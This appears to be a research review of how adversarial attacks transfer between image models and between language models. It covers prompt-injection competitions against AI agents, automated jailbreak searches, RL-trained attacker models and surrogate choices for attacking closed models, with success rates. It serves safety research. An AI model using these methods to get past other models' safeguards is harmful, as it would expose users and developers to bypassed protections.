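Attacks built on hardened encoders barely affect CLIP at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but at 16/255 they do about three quarters as well as a white-box attack. Attacks built on CLIP fail against the hardened encoders at both budgets. High transfer to CLIP therefore requires both a large budget and a hardened surrogate, which fits the results for classifiers.

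### What people see in the altered images

Showing the altered images to people is a more direct way to test whether an attack has changed what a picture shows. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) did this with a standard ResNet-50 and versions hardened at levels 1, 3 and 10. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine animal categories.

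With changes of length 30 from the level 3 network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Changes of the same length from the standard network had very little effect. A 16/255 attack on an image of this size can reach a length of 24.3, which is within the range Gaziv and colleagues tested, while a 4/255 attack can reach only 6.1.

These results support a more specific version of the distortion objection. An attack on a heavily hardened model adds or removes features that people also use, rather than damaging the picture as noise does. With a large enough perturbation budget, it can make a dog look like a bird. A target model that then labels the image "bird" is making the same mistake a person would. Such an attack is a poor test of whether tiny changes can fool a model, and an attacker who needs the image to look innocent can't use it.

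This also makes it harder to tell distortion from attacks on shared features. If hardened networks rely on features that most models and people share, attacks on those features will transfer well and also change what people see. The ostrich example from Awad and colleagues is consistent with both explanations, as is the nearly equal damage that their hardened surrogates did to standard and hardened targets.

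We can't tell how much visible change contributed to their results, because they did not show the images to people. Their training budget of 2/255 corresponds to a length of at most 3.0, the level at which hardening affected human answers most. But Gaziv and colleagues also found that networks hardened with a limit on each pixel value, as these were, affected people much less than networks hardened with a limit on length.

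### Sensitivity maps

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also looks for shared weaknesses without relying on attack success. Its adversarial sensitivity maps reduce the gradient at each pixel value to one of three labels. If $G_i$ is the gradient of the loss at pixel value $i$, the label is

$$L_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |G_i|\le\tau\\ +1 & \text{if } G_i>\tau\\ -1 & \text{if } G_i<-\tau\end{cases}$$

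with a threshold $\tau$ of $10^{-5}$. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. Hardened models have many gradients close to zero, and the labels stop these from adding noise to the comparison.

Among four standard and four hardened classifiers, the hardened models' maps resembled each other even across architectures. Similarity was close to zero between standard models and between standard and hardened ones. Transfer at 4/255, measured by the normalised rate, followed the same pattern. The image encoders gave similar results. Djilani and colleagues also found, by comparing gradients, that those of hardened models point in partly shared directions.

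Attacks can transfer between models even when their maps have low similarity. Maps of standard classifiers have almost nothing in common, yet OPS transferred between these classifiers 71.9% of the time at 16/255. A map, like an ordinary gradient comparison, describes only the clean image.

Input-cleaning defenses, which try to remove an attack before the classifier sees the image, require a different kind of map because some of them have no usable gradient. The method adds random noise to the image five times and records how the cleaned output changes. A pixel value gets 0 if the output there never changes by more than 2/255, and −1 if the output always shifts in the same direction, whatever the sign of the noise. It gets +1 if the output still depends on the noise, and only these locations remain useful to an attacker.

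All the cleaners had positively similar maps, but this is weaker evidence than the result for classifiers, because agreement on −1 counts as much as agreement on +1. Suppose an image has ten pixel values. One cleaner is sensitive only at the first, another only at the second, and both give −1 everywhere else. They have no sensitive location in common, but the cosine is

$$\frac{8-2}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}=0.6$$

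Two effective cleaners could therefore look alike mostly because they suppress changes in the same places.

### Whether one breach exposes a family

The paper's subtitle is "One Breach Exposes the Family", where a family is a set of defenses of the same type, such as adversarially trained classifiers or input cleaners. If the claim is right, an attacker could break a public defense and use the resulting attack against private defenses of the same type, and switching randomly between defenses of one type would add little protection.

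The strongest evidence comes from tests on eight input cleaners. Three are simple methods that apply an averaging filter, add noise and then blur, or use JPEG compression. The other five use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then reconstruct a clean version. The surrogate was a standard ResNet-50 behind a ninth cleaner, a fast diffusion method with three reconstruction steps. Because diffusion is random, each step of the attack averaged the gradient over five runs.

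At 4/255, these attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time on average across the eight cleaners, with a range of 58.0% to 96.2%. Including the classifier with no cleaner raises the average to 80.4%. A few of these errors come from the cleaners themselves, which made the classifier misread between 2% and 13% of unattacked images.

Distortion can't explain most of this, because the budget was small and a targeted version at 16/255 succeeded 82.3% of the time. The hardened surrogate was also essential. With the classifier behind the diffusion cleaner DiffPure, ordinary PGD on the classifier alone fooled it only 6.0% of the time, compared with 63.6% when the attack ran through the surrogate cleaner. A weak surrogate cleaner was not enough, since attacks through the averaging filter succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

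But every cleaner protected the same ResNet-50, and the attacker had its weights, so only the cleaning step was unknown. The paper argues that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable, because attacks through weak cleaners failed against strong ones. Those failures show that the cleaner matters, but not whether attacks would transfer to an unknown classifier. At the same budget, PGD attacks built on ResNet-50 fooled other standard architectures only 2.8% of the time, so success against a fully private system would probably be much lower. The experiment does show that a private cleaner gives little protection to a public classifier.

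Adversarially trained classifiers held up much better. At 4/255, PGD attacks transferred between four hardened architectures only 5.8% of the time, and OPS did about the same. Even white-box attacks on these models succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. The normalised rate averages about 0.18 over the 12 pairs and never exceeds 0.33, so transferred attacks succeeded at most about a third as often as white-box attacks on the same model. At 16/255, average transfer rose to 37.2% for PGD and 48.5% for OPS, but the distortion objection applies again at that budget.

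The hardened image encoders were more alike than the four classifiers, since they share an architecture and the language model behind them. At 4/255, attacks built on FARE succeeded against SimCLIP 11.6% of the time, nearly as often as a white-box attack on SimCLIP (12.8%). The white-box figures are not a true upper limit, because at 16/255 attacks transferred from TeCoA did slightly better against SimCLIP than the white-box attack.

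The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the subtitle. Defenses of the same type share some weaknesses, and an attacker who knows the rest of the system can exploit them very effectively. For adversarially trained classifiers, the prediction that breaching one will expose the others depends on future attacks being much stronger.

### Reconciling the image studies

The studies disagree less when we group them by how heavily they hardened the surrogate, how large a perturbation they allowed and whether the attack was targeted. The table compares surrogates only for attacks on standard targets, because most of the evidence on hardened targets favours a hardened surrogate.

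| Study | Surrogate's hardening | Attack | Better surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Mild (length 0.1) | Targeted, 16/255 | Hardened, by a wide margin |
| *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* | Mild | Both kinds, 4/255 | Little difference on average |
| Awad and colleagues | Intermediate (2/255) | Untargeted, 16/255 | Hardened, by 6.3 points |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* | Heavy | Untargeted PGD, 16/255 | Hardened, but with a different architecture |
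| Fenaux and colleagues | Heavy | Untargeted, 4/255 and 8/255 | Standard, by a wide margin |

Much of the pattern follows from how large the attack's changes are relative to those used to train the surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues attacked with the same budgets that the benchmark uses to measure robustness. Hardened surrogates are designed to resist changes of that size, so the search finds little that would damage another model. Awad and colleagues allowed changes eight times as large as those in training, and Springer and colleagues allowed changes about 240 times as large for their mildly hardened surrogates. Changes that large can overcome the surrogate's resistance and alter features that other models also use.

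The ratio is not the whole explanation. At level 5, the attacks on Springer and colleagues' surrogates were still about five times as long as the changes used in training, yet targeted success had already fallen well below its peak. The attacker's goal probably accounts for part of this. An untargeted attack only has to disturb features that the target model relies on, while a targeted attack has to produce the right combination of features for one class, which is harder if the surrogate ignores some of the features the target model uses. As hardening increases, it should therefore hurt targeted attacks before untargeted ones. The tests on commercial services fit this, since untargeted attacks at 16/255 from a level 5 surrogate still beat those from a standard surrogate on two of the three services.

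The search method also matters. At 16/255, OPS built on a standard ConvNeXt-B averaged 95.5%, compared with 78.5% for plain PGD on the hardened Swin-B. An attacker with a large perturbation budget and a good search method may not need a hardened surrogate.

The distortion objection applies most strongly to the results of Awad and colleagues, whose attacks were both large and untargeted, and much less to the targeted results from 2021. In those, attacks from mildly hardened surrogates often made a classifier choose one assigned class out of 1,000. Blurring or noise might make a classifier wrong, but would almost never make it choose the assigned class.

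A targeted attack could still succeed by visibly repainting the picture. When Gaziv and colleagues used a level 3 network to make changes of length 30, people chose the attacker's category about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Changes from a level 1 network had a much weaker effect on people. If repainting drove the 2021 results, targeted success should also have been higher at level 3 than at level 0.1. Against convolutional networks, it instead peaked at level 0.1 and then fell.

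The results for CLIP are less certain, because attack success on CLIP was still rising between hardening levels 0.1 and 1. Neither the human tests nor the stricter protocols settle this directly, because Gaziv and colleagues tested no network hardened below level 1, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* used only a standard surrogate for its targeted tests on classifiers.

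## Attacks that beat robust language models also beat weaker ones

The largest body of evidence on transfer between language models comes from two public competitions in which people attacked finished models from many developers. In both, attacks that beat the most robust models usually worked on less robust ones too, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on robust ones. These results suggest that hardening surrogates could help, but neither competition tested this by comparing a model with a hardened version of itself, and the results may simply reflect robust models filtering out weak attacks.

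### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to find weaknesses in AI systems, held the first competition in March and April 2025. The targets were AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or databases to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 of these made an agent break its rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants could attack in direct conversation or by prompt injection. They did not know which model they were attacking, but they saw its responses immediately and could revise their attacks.

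The organisers then tried attacks that had beaten one model on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten more robust models tended to beat less robust ones as well. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Some models, including o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer.

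The attacks that transferred best were those that had beaten Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o3. However, o3 joined the competition late, and the organisers warn that this may have raised the attack success rate against it. Its late entry may also have made the attacks that beat it look more transferable. Participants had already spent weeks refining attacks on other models, so some of the attacks that beat o3 probably worked widely before it joined.

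### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a second Gray Swan competition, this one limited to prompt injection. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In each scenario, the participant controlled one fixed piece of the data the agent would read, such as the text of an email. A successful attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

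Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in only 13.

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They reran each one on the original 13 models and on two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Four of the 15 models can't process images and faced only 2,449 of the attacks. The table gives the success rates (%) they report for several sources.

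| Source of the attacks | Attacks in sample | On Claude Opus 4.5 | On other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50 (rerun) | 44–81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10 | up to 69 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5 | over 10 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0 | 1 on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64 on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL practically never worked on Opus. The difference was much smaller against the more vulnerable models, where the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL also did well.

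Across the whole sample, 2.5% of the attacks succeeded against Opus and 53% against Qwen3 VL. These figures include attacks that had already beaten the same model. At least half of the 44 attacks that had already beaten Opus worked on it again, and these repeats account for about a third or more of its roughly 67 failures. Attacks from other models beat Opus at most 1.7% of the time.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government centre that helped analyse the data, describes the asymmetry in similar terms. Dziemian (2026) goes further in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, arguing that an attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably break everything. A single attack transferred from Opus could still fail on a given model more than half the time, but an attacker with several would have much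 better odds. If five attacks each had a 44% chance and succeeded or failed independently, at least one would work about 94% of the time. Attacks that share an idea are unlikely to be independent, though.

### What may exaggerate the asymmetry

Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may make transfer look stronger than it is. For example, someone might develop an attack on an easy model and then use it successfully on Opus. It would then count as an Opus attack, and its repeat success on the easy model would count as transfer. The organisers removed duplicates only within each combination of model and scenario, so identical text could enter the sample under several models.

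Effort was also uneven, with the 50 most active participants making about 88% of both the attempts and the successful attacks. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's number of attackers and its success rate, so Opus probably didn't look robust merely because few people tried it. But a few skilled people may have written most of the attacks that beat it, and those attacks may have transferred well because of their writers' skill.

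With only 44 attacks from Opus, a 50% transfer rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points from chance alone. The true margin is wider because attacks by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. The organisers also ran each attack only once per model, and attacks often failed even on the model they had originally beaten.

Attacks from robust models may also transfer more often because they come from easier scenarios. The 44 attacks from Opus come from at most 17 of the 41 scenarios, presumably ones in which most models are easy to beat, whereas attacks from weak models cover nearly all 41. Suppose a target falls to 70% of attacks in easy scenarios and 20% in hard ones, whatever their source. Even with no difference in attack quality, attacks from a robust model that fails only in easy scenarios would transfer 70% of the time, compared with 45% for attacks from a weak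 model that are split evenly between easy and hard scenarios.

This can't fully explain why attacks from Qwen3 VL failed on Opus. There were at most 28 scenarios in which no participant beat Opus. With nine attacks per scenario, those scenarios account for at most 252 of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL. At least 24 attacks came from scenarios in which a participant did beat Opus, and almost none of those attacks worked.

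### A hardened model among the sources

One source, SecAlign-70B, is an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights) that Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection. *Meta SecAlign* (2025) reports attack success rates near zero on benchmarks, but human participants were much more successful than the benchmark attacks. The sample contains 217 successful attacks on SecAlign-70B, almost five times as many as on Opus. Each scenario could contribute at most nine successful attacks, so participants must have beaten the model in at least 25 scenarios.

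Attacks from SecAlign-70B transferred to Opus less well than attacks from Opus transferred to other models. Apart from attacks that had beaten Opus itself, only those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus more than 10% of the time, so the success rate for attacks from SecAlign-70B was at most 10%. Dziemian and colleagues group SecAlign-70B with the other open-weight models, which were generally less robust, and they found that attacks from vulnerable models worked mainly on other vulnerable models.

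Hardening a model against one kind of attack evidently doesn't guarantee that it will resist determined people, or that attacks found on it will beat the best-defended systems. Hardening may still have helped, but the competition didn't include the unhardened version of SecAlign-70B, so we can't compare attacks found on the two models.

### Selecting strong attacks and producing them

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often use simpler tricks. They may be right, but differences in attack strength alone could also produce the asymmetry. Suppose attacks differ only in strength, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that any attack stronger than 0.5 beats a weak model while any attack stronger than 0.9 beats a robust one.

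An attacker might write 100 attacks and try them all on a weak model and a robust one. If 50 beat the weak model, and 10 of those are the only ones that beat the robust model, the transfer rate is 20% from weak to robust and 100% from robust to weak. This large asymmetry arises even though testing on the robust model only identified the ten strongest existing attacks and did not improve any of them.

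A robust model can be even more useful if the attacker revises failed attacks. Suppose each revision adds 0.1 to an attack's strength, and the attacker revises each attack up to four times, stopping once it succeeds. The table shows what the same 100 starting attacks would yield.

| Method | Model attacked | Attacks that succeed | Strong enough to beat the robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | Weak | 50 | 10 |
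| No revision | Robust | 10 | 10 |
| Up to four revisions | Weak | 90 | 10 |
| Up to four revisions | Robust | 50 | 50 |

On the weak model, revision turns 40 failures into successes, but all 40 stop at a strength between 0.5 and 0.6. On the robust model, the attacker has to keep revising and ends up with 50 strong attacks instead of 10. This takes 400 attempts instead of 240, but the share of attempts that produce a strong attack is three times as high.

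Participants in the competitions revised their attacks. In 2026 they made about four attempts for every attack they submitted for judging, so robust models may well have led them to write stronger ones. The success rates are slight evidence of this. If all the models had faced the same fixed pool of attacks, differing only in strength, about 38% of the attacks that beat Claude Haiku 4.5 would also have beaten Opus (the 0.5% success rate against Opus divided by the 1.3% rate against Haiku). The actual share was at most 10%.

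We would expect a shortfall like this if people stopped improving an attack once it had beaten Haiku. In the example with revision, each attempt beats the robust model a third as often as the weak one, but only 11% of the attacks developed on the weak model beat the robust one. The shortfall could also arise because some attacks exploit quirks of Haiku, or because some succeeded by luck and failed when rerun.

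*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* examined 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models and found that transfer depended on both the attack's strength against the source model and how similarly the source and target models represented ordinary prompts. This fits the 2025 finding that models from one developer share weaknesses. A robust source model could therefore be a poor choice if it has little in common with the target.

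A source model with a high transfer rate may still yield few working attacks. Every 1,000 attempts on Opus gave about five successes, of which two to four would beat a given other model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 attempts gave about 85 successes, so Gemini would produce as many working attacks if only 3% to 5% of them transferred. Against vulnerable targets, weak sources probably exceed that rate easily, as Qwen3 VL did with 25% to 64%. The transfer rate matters most to an attacker with a single chance, but a tester who can try hundreds of attacks may get more from a weaker source.

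### Fixed attacks and adapted strategies

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) provides better evidence that robust models can help produce strong attacks. It describes an automated system for attacking vision-language models, in which one language model proposes general strategies and another turns each strategy into a specific combination of picture and text. When an attack fails, the system classifies the reason and revises the attack, up to five times. The researchers ran this search separately on DeepSeek-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o, using 500 harmful questions.

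They then measured transfer in two ways. In one test, they sent the finished attacks to the other models unchanged. In the other, they transferred only the strategies and let the system write and revise new attacks on the target. The table gives success rates (%).

| Model searched | Unchanged, on DeepSeek-VL | Unchanged, on Qwen2.5-VL | Unchanged, on GPT-4o | Adapted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
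| DeepSeek-VL | 98.6 | 91.2 | 18.8 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.6 | 98.0 | 29.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.8 | 97.8 | 87.6 | 87.6 |

Attacks reused without changes show the same asymmetry as the competitions. Those developed on GPT-4o beat the two weaker models almost every time, but those developed on the weaker models usually failed on GPT-4o.

The last column shows that once the system could adapt the strategies from the weaker models to GPT-4o, they worked almost as well as strategies it had discovered on GPT-4o. This suggests that the strategies themselves were not the problem. Selection alone can't explain the result, because the system created most of the attacks that beat GPT-4o while searching against it. Some of the gain may come just from having several tries at a model whose answers vary.

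An attacker who can't query the target still needs to know whether attacks adapted to one robust model also beat a different robust model. Li and colleagues did not test this. Their system succeeded 61.6% of the time when it searched directly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they left that model out of the transfer tests. The other two targets were so easy to beat that a better source model could hardly improve the results. On DeepSeek-VL, attacks transferred from GPT-4o did only 0.2 points better than attacks developed on DeepSeek-VL itself.

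In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) tested attacks found on a fairly robust open-weight model against closed ones. Their automated search generates an earlier conversation that makes a harmful request look like a natural next step. Of the four open-weight models they attacked, OpenAI's gpt-oss:120B was the hardest to beat. The search got substantially harmful answers to 40% of 50 test requests with 10 attempts per request, and to 90% with 100 attempts.

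Forty of the most successful attacks on gpt-oss:120B were sent, unchanged, to five closed models. Of these, 90% worked on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% (7 of 40) worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% (6 of 40) on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These results fit the asymmetry if the Claude models are more robust than gpt-oss:120B, as the success of earlier Claude models in the competitions suggests. The search also stopped working on a request once it had received the highest possible harm score, so it didn't select for attacks stronger than gpt-oss:120B required. But all 40 attacks came from the same model. Without attacks from a weaker model on the same five targets, we can't tell whether the robustness of gpt-oss:120B contributed to the high rates on GPT-5 and Gemini.

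### Attacks that weaker models cannot follow

Some attacks work on capable models but fail on weaker ones because the weaker models can't do the task the attack depends on. Li and colleagues tested several earlier attacks on the same set of models. MML rotates or mirrors an image that contains the harmful request and has the model restore it first. SI-Attack scrambles the order of pictures and text, and CS-DJ relies on the model reading text inside small parts of a larger image. The table gives their success rates (%).

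| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepSeek-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 97.8 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SI-Attack | 68.6 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| CS-DJ | 65.9 | 20.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

TreeTeaming beat LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL at least 98% of the time, so neither is robust in any useful sense. They withstand MML only because they can't decipher the request. GPT-4o is the hardest of the four models to beat with TreeTeaming and the easiest to beat with MML, which means the models can't be ranked on a single scale of strength.

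An attack that beats a robust model should beat a less robust one only if the less robust model has the abilities the attack depends on. Similarly, if a surrogate is much less capable than the target, an attack may fail only because the surrogate lacks those abilities. A search on that surrogate would then discard attacks that might have beaten the target.

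## Automated attacks on hardened language models

In the Gray Swan competitions, attacks that beat the most robust models usually worked on others too, but the models differed in many ways besides hardening. Automated attacks could isolate the effect of hardening, because a researcher can run the same search on one model before and after it is hardened. In one form of automated attack, the attacker searches for a text that works on a surrogate, then sends it to the target unchanged. In another, the attacker trains a second language model to write attacks. That model can write a new text for each target and task, so its ability to write attacks may transfer even when no single text does.

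### The missing comparison

Researchers could find out whether hardened surrogates yield stronger attacks by running the same search, with the same effort, on an open-weight model and a hardened version of it, then testing both sets of attacks on the same targets. None of the studies below did this, which is the main gap in the evidence on language models. Springer and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on image classifiers in 2021.

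Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, came closest. Their system, RL-Hammer, trains an attacker model by trial and error. The attacker writes an injected instruction, a target model reads it during a task, and the attacker earns a reward if the target carries it out. One attacker trained only against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. Another trained against both that model and Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of it that Meta hardened against prompt injection. The table gives success rates (%) over 100 test cases on models that neither attacker had trained against.

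| Target | Standard opponent only | Standard and hardened opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 2 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 13 | 11 |

Adding the hardened model clearly helped against four of the eight targets, and the average over the seven commercial models rose from 2.1% to 14.9%. The largest gain was on SecAlign-70B. Meta hardened that model in the same way as the opponent, so this gain may come more from their similarity than from hardening in general.

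The hardened model was added alongside the standard one instead of replacing it, so this is not the controlled comparison. Adding any second model might help by keeping the attacker from relying on the quirks of one model, and the main results include no attacker trained against two standard models. Chance may also have contributed, because an attacker tends to settle on one style of attack during training. The results don't show the variation across repeated runs.

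Results varied widely with other robust opponents. With GPT-4o as the second opponent, the attacker succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% against Claude 4 Sonnet. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the second opponent, it succeeded 83% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, but only 8% against Gemini and 2% against GPT-4o. Simple attacks had almost never worked on either opponent, so resistance to them doesn't reliably predict which opponent will be useful.

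### Attack texts built on hardened surrogates

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested fixed jailbreak prompts found using three surrogates, two of them hardened. In the search, one language model writes candidate prompts, a second explains why some came closer to success than others, and a third revises the instructions for the next round. A prompt is closer to success if the surrogate assigns a higher probability to a reply that opens by agreeing to the request. These probabilities aren't available for closed models, so the search needs an open-weight surrogate.

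Llama-2-7B had ordinary safety training. Llama-3-RR is a version of Llama-3-8B with further training against jailbreaks, and R2D2 went through adversarial training against automatically generated suffixes. The table gives success rates (%) on 50 harmful requests. The first figure is the share of requests for which any prompt from the search worked on the target, and the second is the share when only the most promising prompt was sent. The last column shows results for a search that averaged the loss over all three surrogates and sent every prompt.

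| Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-RR | R2D2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 / 4 | 18 / 2 | 14 / 2 | 36 |
| o1-preview | 6 / 10 | 30 / 14 | 24 / 10 | 56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 / 12 | 54 / 18 | 66 / 12 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 94 / 34 | 78 / 28 | 90 / 42 | 86 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 96 / 50 | 84 / 34 | 96 / 56 | 96 |
| Cygnet | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 |

When the attacker sent every prompt, the average success rate across the six targets was almost the same with Llama-2-7B (44.7%) as with Llama-3-RR (44.3%). Llama-3-RR did better against the two well-guarded models, o1-preview and Claude, and worse against the three that were easier to beat. This resembles the image results, where hardened surrogates worked better against hardened targets. But the two surrogates come from different generations of Llama, and only the gap on o1-preview is large for a test of 50 requests. Sending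 more prompts to o1-preview appeared to lower success with Llama-2-7B from 10% to 6%, so chance alone can evidently shift these figures by a few points.

Cygnet is a variant of Llama-3-RR with a strict safety filter, but prompts developed against Llama-3-RR worked on it for only one request in 50. Combining the surrogates made attacks much more successful on Claude and o1-preview but helped little on other targets. Against well-guarded targets, using varied surrogates may therefore matter more than how hardened any one of them is.

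A hardened model can resist one attack and still be vulnerable to another. GCG, the gradient-based suffix search, never succeeded against R2D2, while the search by Sabbaghi and colleagues succeeded on every request. The same search succeeded on 60% of requests against Llama-2-7B and 44% against Llama-3-RR. R2D2 was thus the easiest of the three surrogates to attack with this search, and the prompts found by attacking it had the highest average transfer.

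The search also succeeded on 88% of requests against the unhardened Llama-3-8B, but the transfer results don't include attacks built on that model, so they can't be compared directly with attacks built on Llama-3-RR.

Jailbreaks were harder to find on the hardened version, Llama-3-RR. Of those the search found, 57% came after the third round, compared with 37% on Llama-2-7B. The loss on Llama-3-RR also stayed well above the loss on Llama-3-8B throughout. Even so, successful attempts had lower losses on average than failed ones, so the loss was still a useful guide for the search.

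### Constraints that make transfer worse

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that extra demands on the search can hurt GCG, which suggests that hardened surrogates don't help simply by making the search more demanding. GCG searches for text that makes the surrogate begin its reply with one exact sentence, which imposes two demands a jailbreak doesn't need to meet. The reply has to open in a style the model might not use by itself, and it has to match the sentence to the last token, although models differ in details such as how they format a numbered step.

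They removed each demand separately, then both together. The table shows success rates (%) on two source models and their average across seven other models.

| Demands removed | On Llama-3-8B | From Llama-3-8B to others | On Llama-2-7B | From Llama-2-7B to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 | 20.5 |
| Exact later tokens | 25.8 | 14.1 | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| Unnatural opening | 51.0 | 44.8 | 81.7 | 49.3 |
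| Both | 85.2 | 50.3 | 77.8 | 49.9 |

Nearly all the gain in transfer came from dropping the unnatural opening, and the gain was largest on weakly guarded targets. The success rate of attacks transferred from Llama-3-8B rose from 17.8% to 88.2% on Vicuna, but only from 5.8% to 13.5% on GPT-4.

Yang and colleagues explain this by dividing the prompts that beat the source model into those that also beat the target and those that don't. A constraint improves transfer if it rules out a larger share of the source-only prompts than of the shared ones. Suppose 100 prompts beat the source and 40 of them also beat the target, for a transfer rate of 40%. A constraint that removes 50 of the 60 source-only prompts and 10 of the shared ones raises the rate to 75%. One that removes 20 source-only prompts and 35 shared ones lowers it to 11%. The image method RAP, which requires an attack to keep working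 under an opposing change, appears to act like the first constraint, and requiring the exact opening sentence appears to act like the second.

Hardening a surrogate could help attacks transfer to other models if the prompts it rules out exploited weaknesses peculiar to the surrogate, but it could hurt transfer if the remaining prompts work only because of peculiarities in the hardening. The two source models here offer slight evidence that attacks don't transfer better just because the surrogate was harder to beat. Llama-3-8B was harder for the original search to beat than Llama-2-7B, but its attacks did slightly worse on the six targets they shared, with either version of the search.

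### When attacks transfer at all

Attacks often transfer poorly between language models, whatever the surrogate. *Guiding not Forcing* and the study of shared representations discussed below both cite *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) as evidence that automatically optimised text triggers often fail on other models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, a version of the study of 33 jailbreaks and 20 models, traced much of the variation to how alike two models are. They gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model represents most similarly. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, then

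$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

No pair of models with high similarity had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This suggests improving a surrogate by making it more like the target instead of harder to fool. Angell and colleagues did this by distillation, training the surrogate to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests so that it kept its safety training. The target never received a harmful request. In the largest of three experiments, similarity between Gemma-2 27B and Qwen-2.5 14B rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models agreed on about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from about 44.

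They measured transfer as the average success on the target of all prompts that were strong on the surrogate:

$$\frac{1}{|\bar{\mathcal{A}}|}\sum_{p\in\bar{\mathcal{A}}}\delta(p,\text{target}),\qquad \bar{\mathcal{A}}=\{p:\mu(p,\text{surrogate})\ge\tau\}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\delta$ are the mean and highest harmfulness scores over ten replies, and $\tau$ is the threshold for a strong prompt. Distillation raised this measure for all three pairs of models. The collection of jailbreaks and the target were fixed, so the gain can only come from the choice of prompts that enter $\bar{\mathcal{A}}$. This means the distilled surrogate better predicted which existing jailbreaks would work. In a second test, white-box attacks built on the distilled surrogates transferred better at every threshold, so distillation also helped to produce new jailbreaks.

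Distillation barely changed the similarity of models from the same family, and it was tested only on open-weight targets. Angell and colleagues did not compare it with hardening or combine the two. In terms of the image theory, distillation affects the agreement between models, whereas mild hardening mainly affects smoothness, so the two might well complement each other.

Similarity matters even more for attacks that alter a model's internal numbers directly. For two networks that differ only by a random rotation of their internal coordinates, Gupta and colleagues calculated that such an attack keeps, on average, a fraction

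$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of its original effect, where $H$ is the number of internal coordinates. For 4,096 coordinates that is about 1.2%, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

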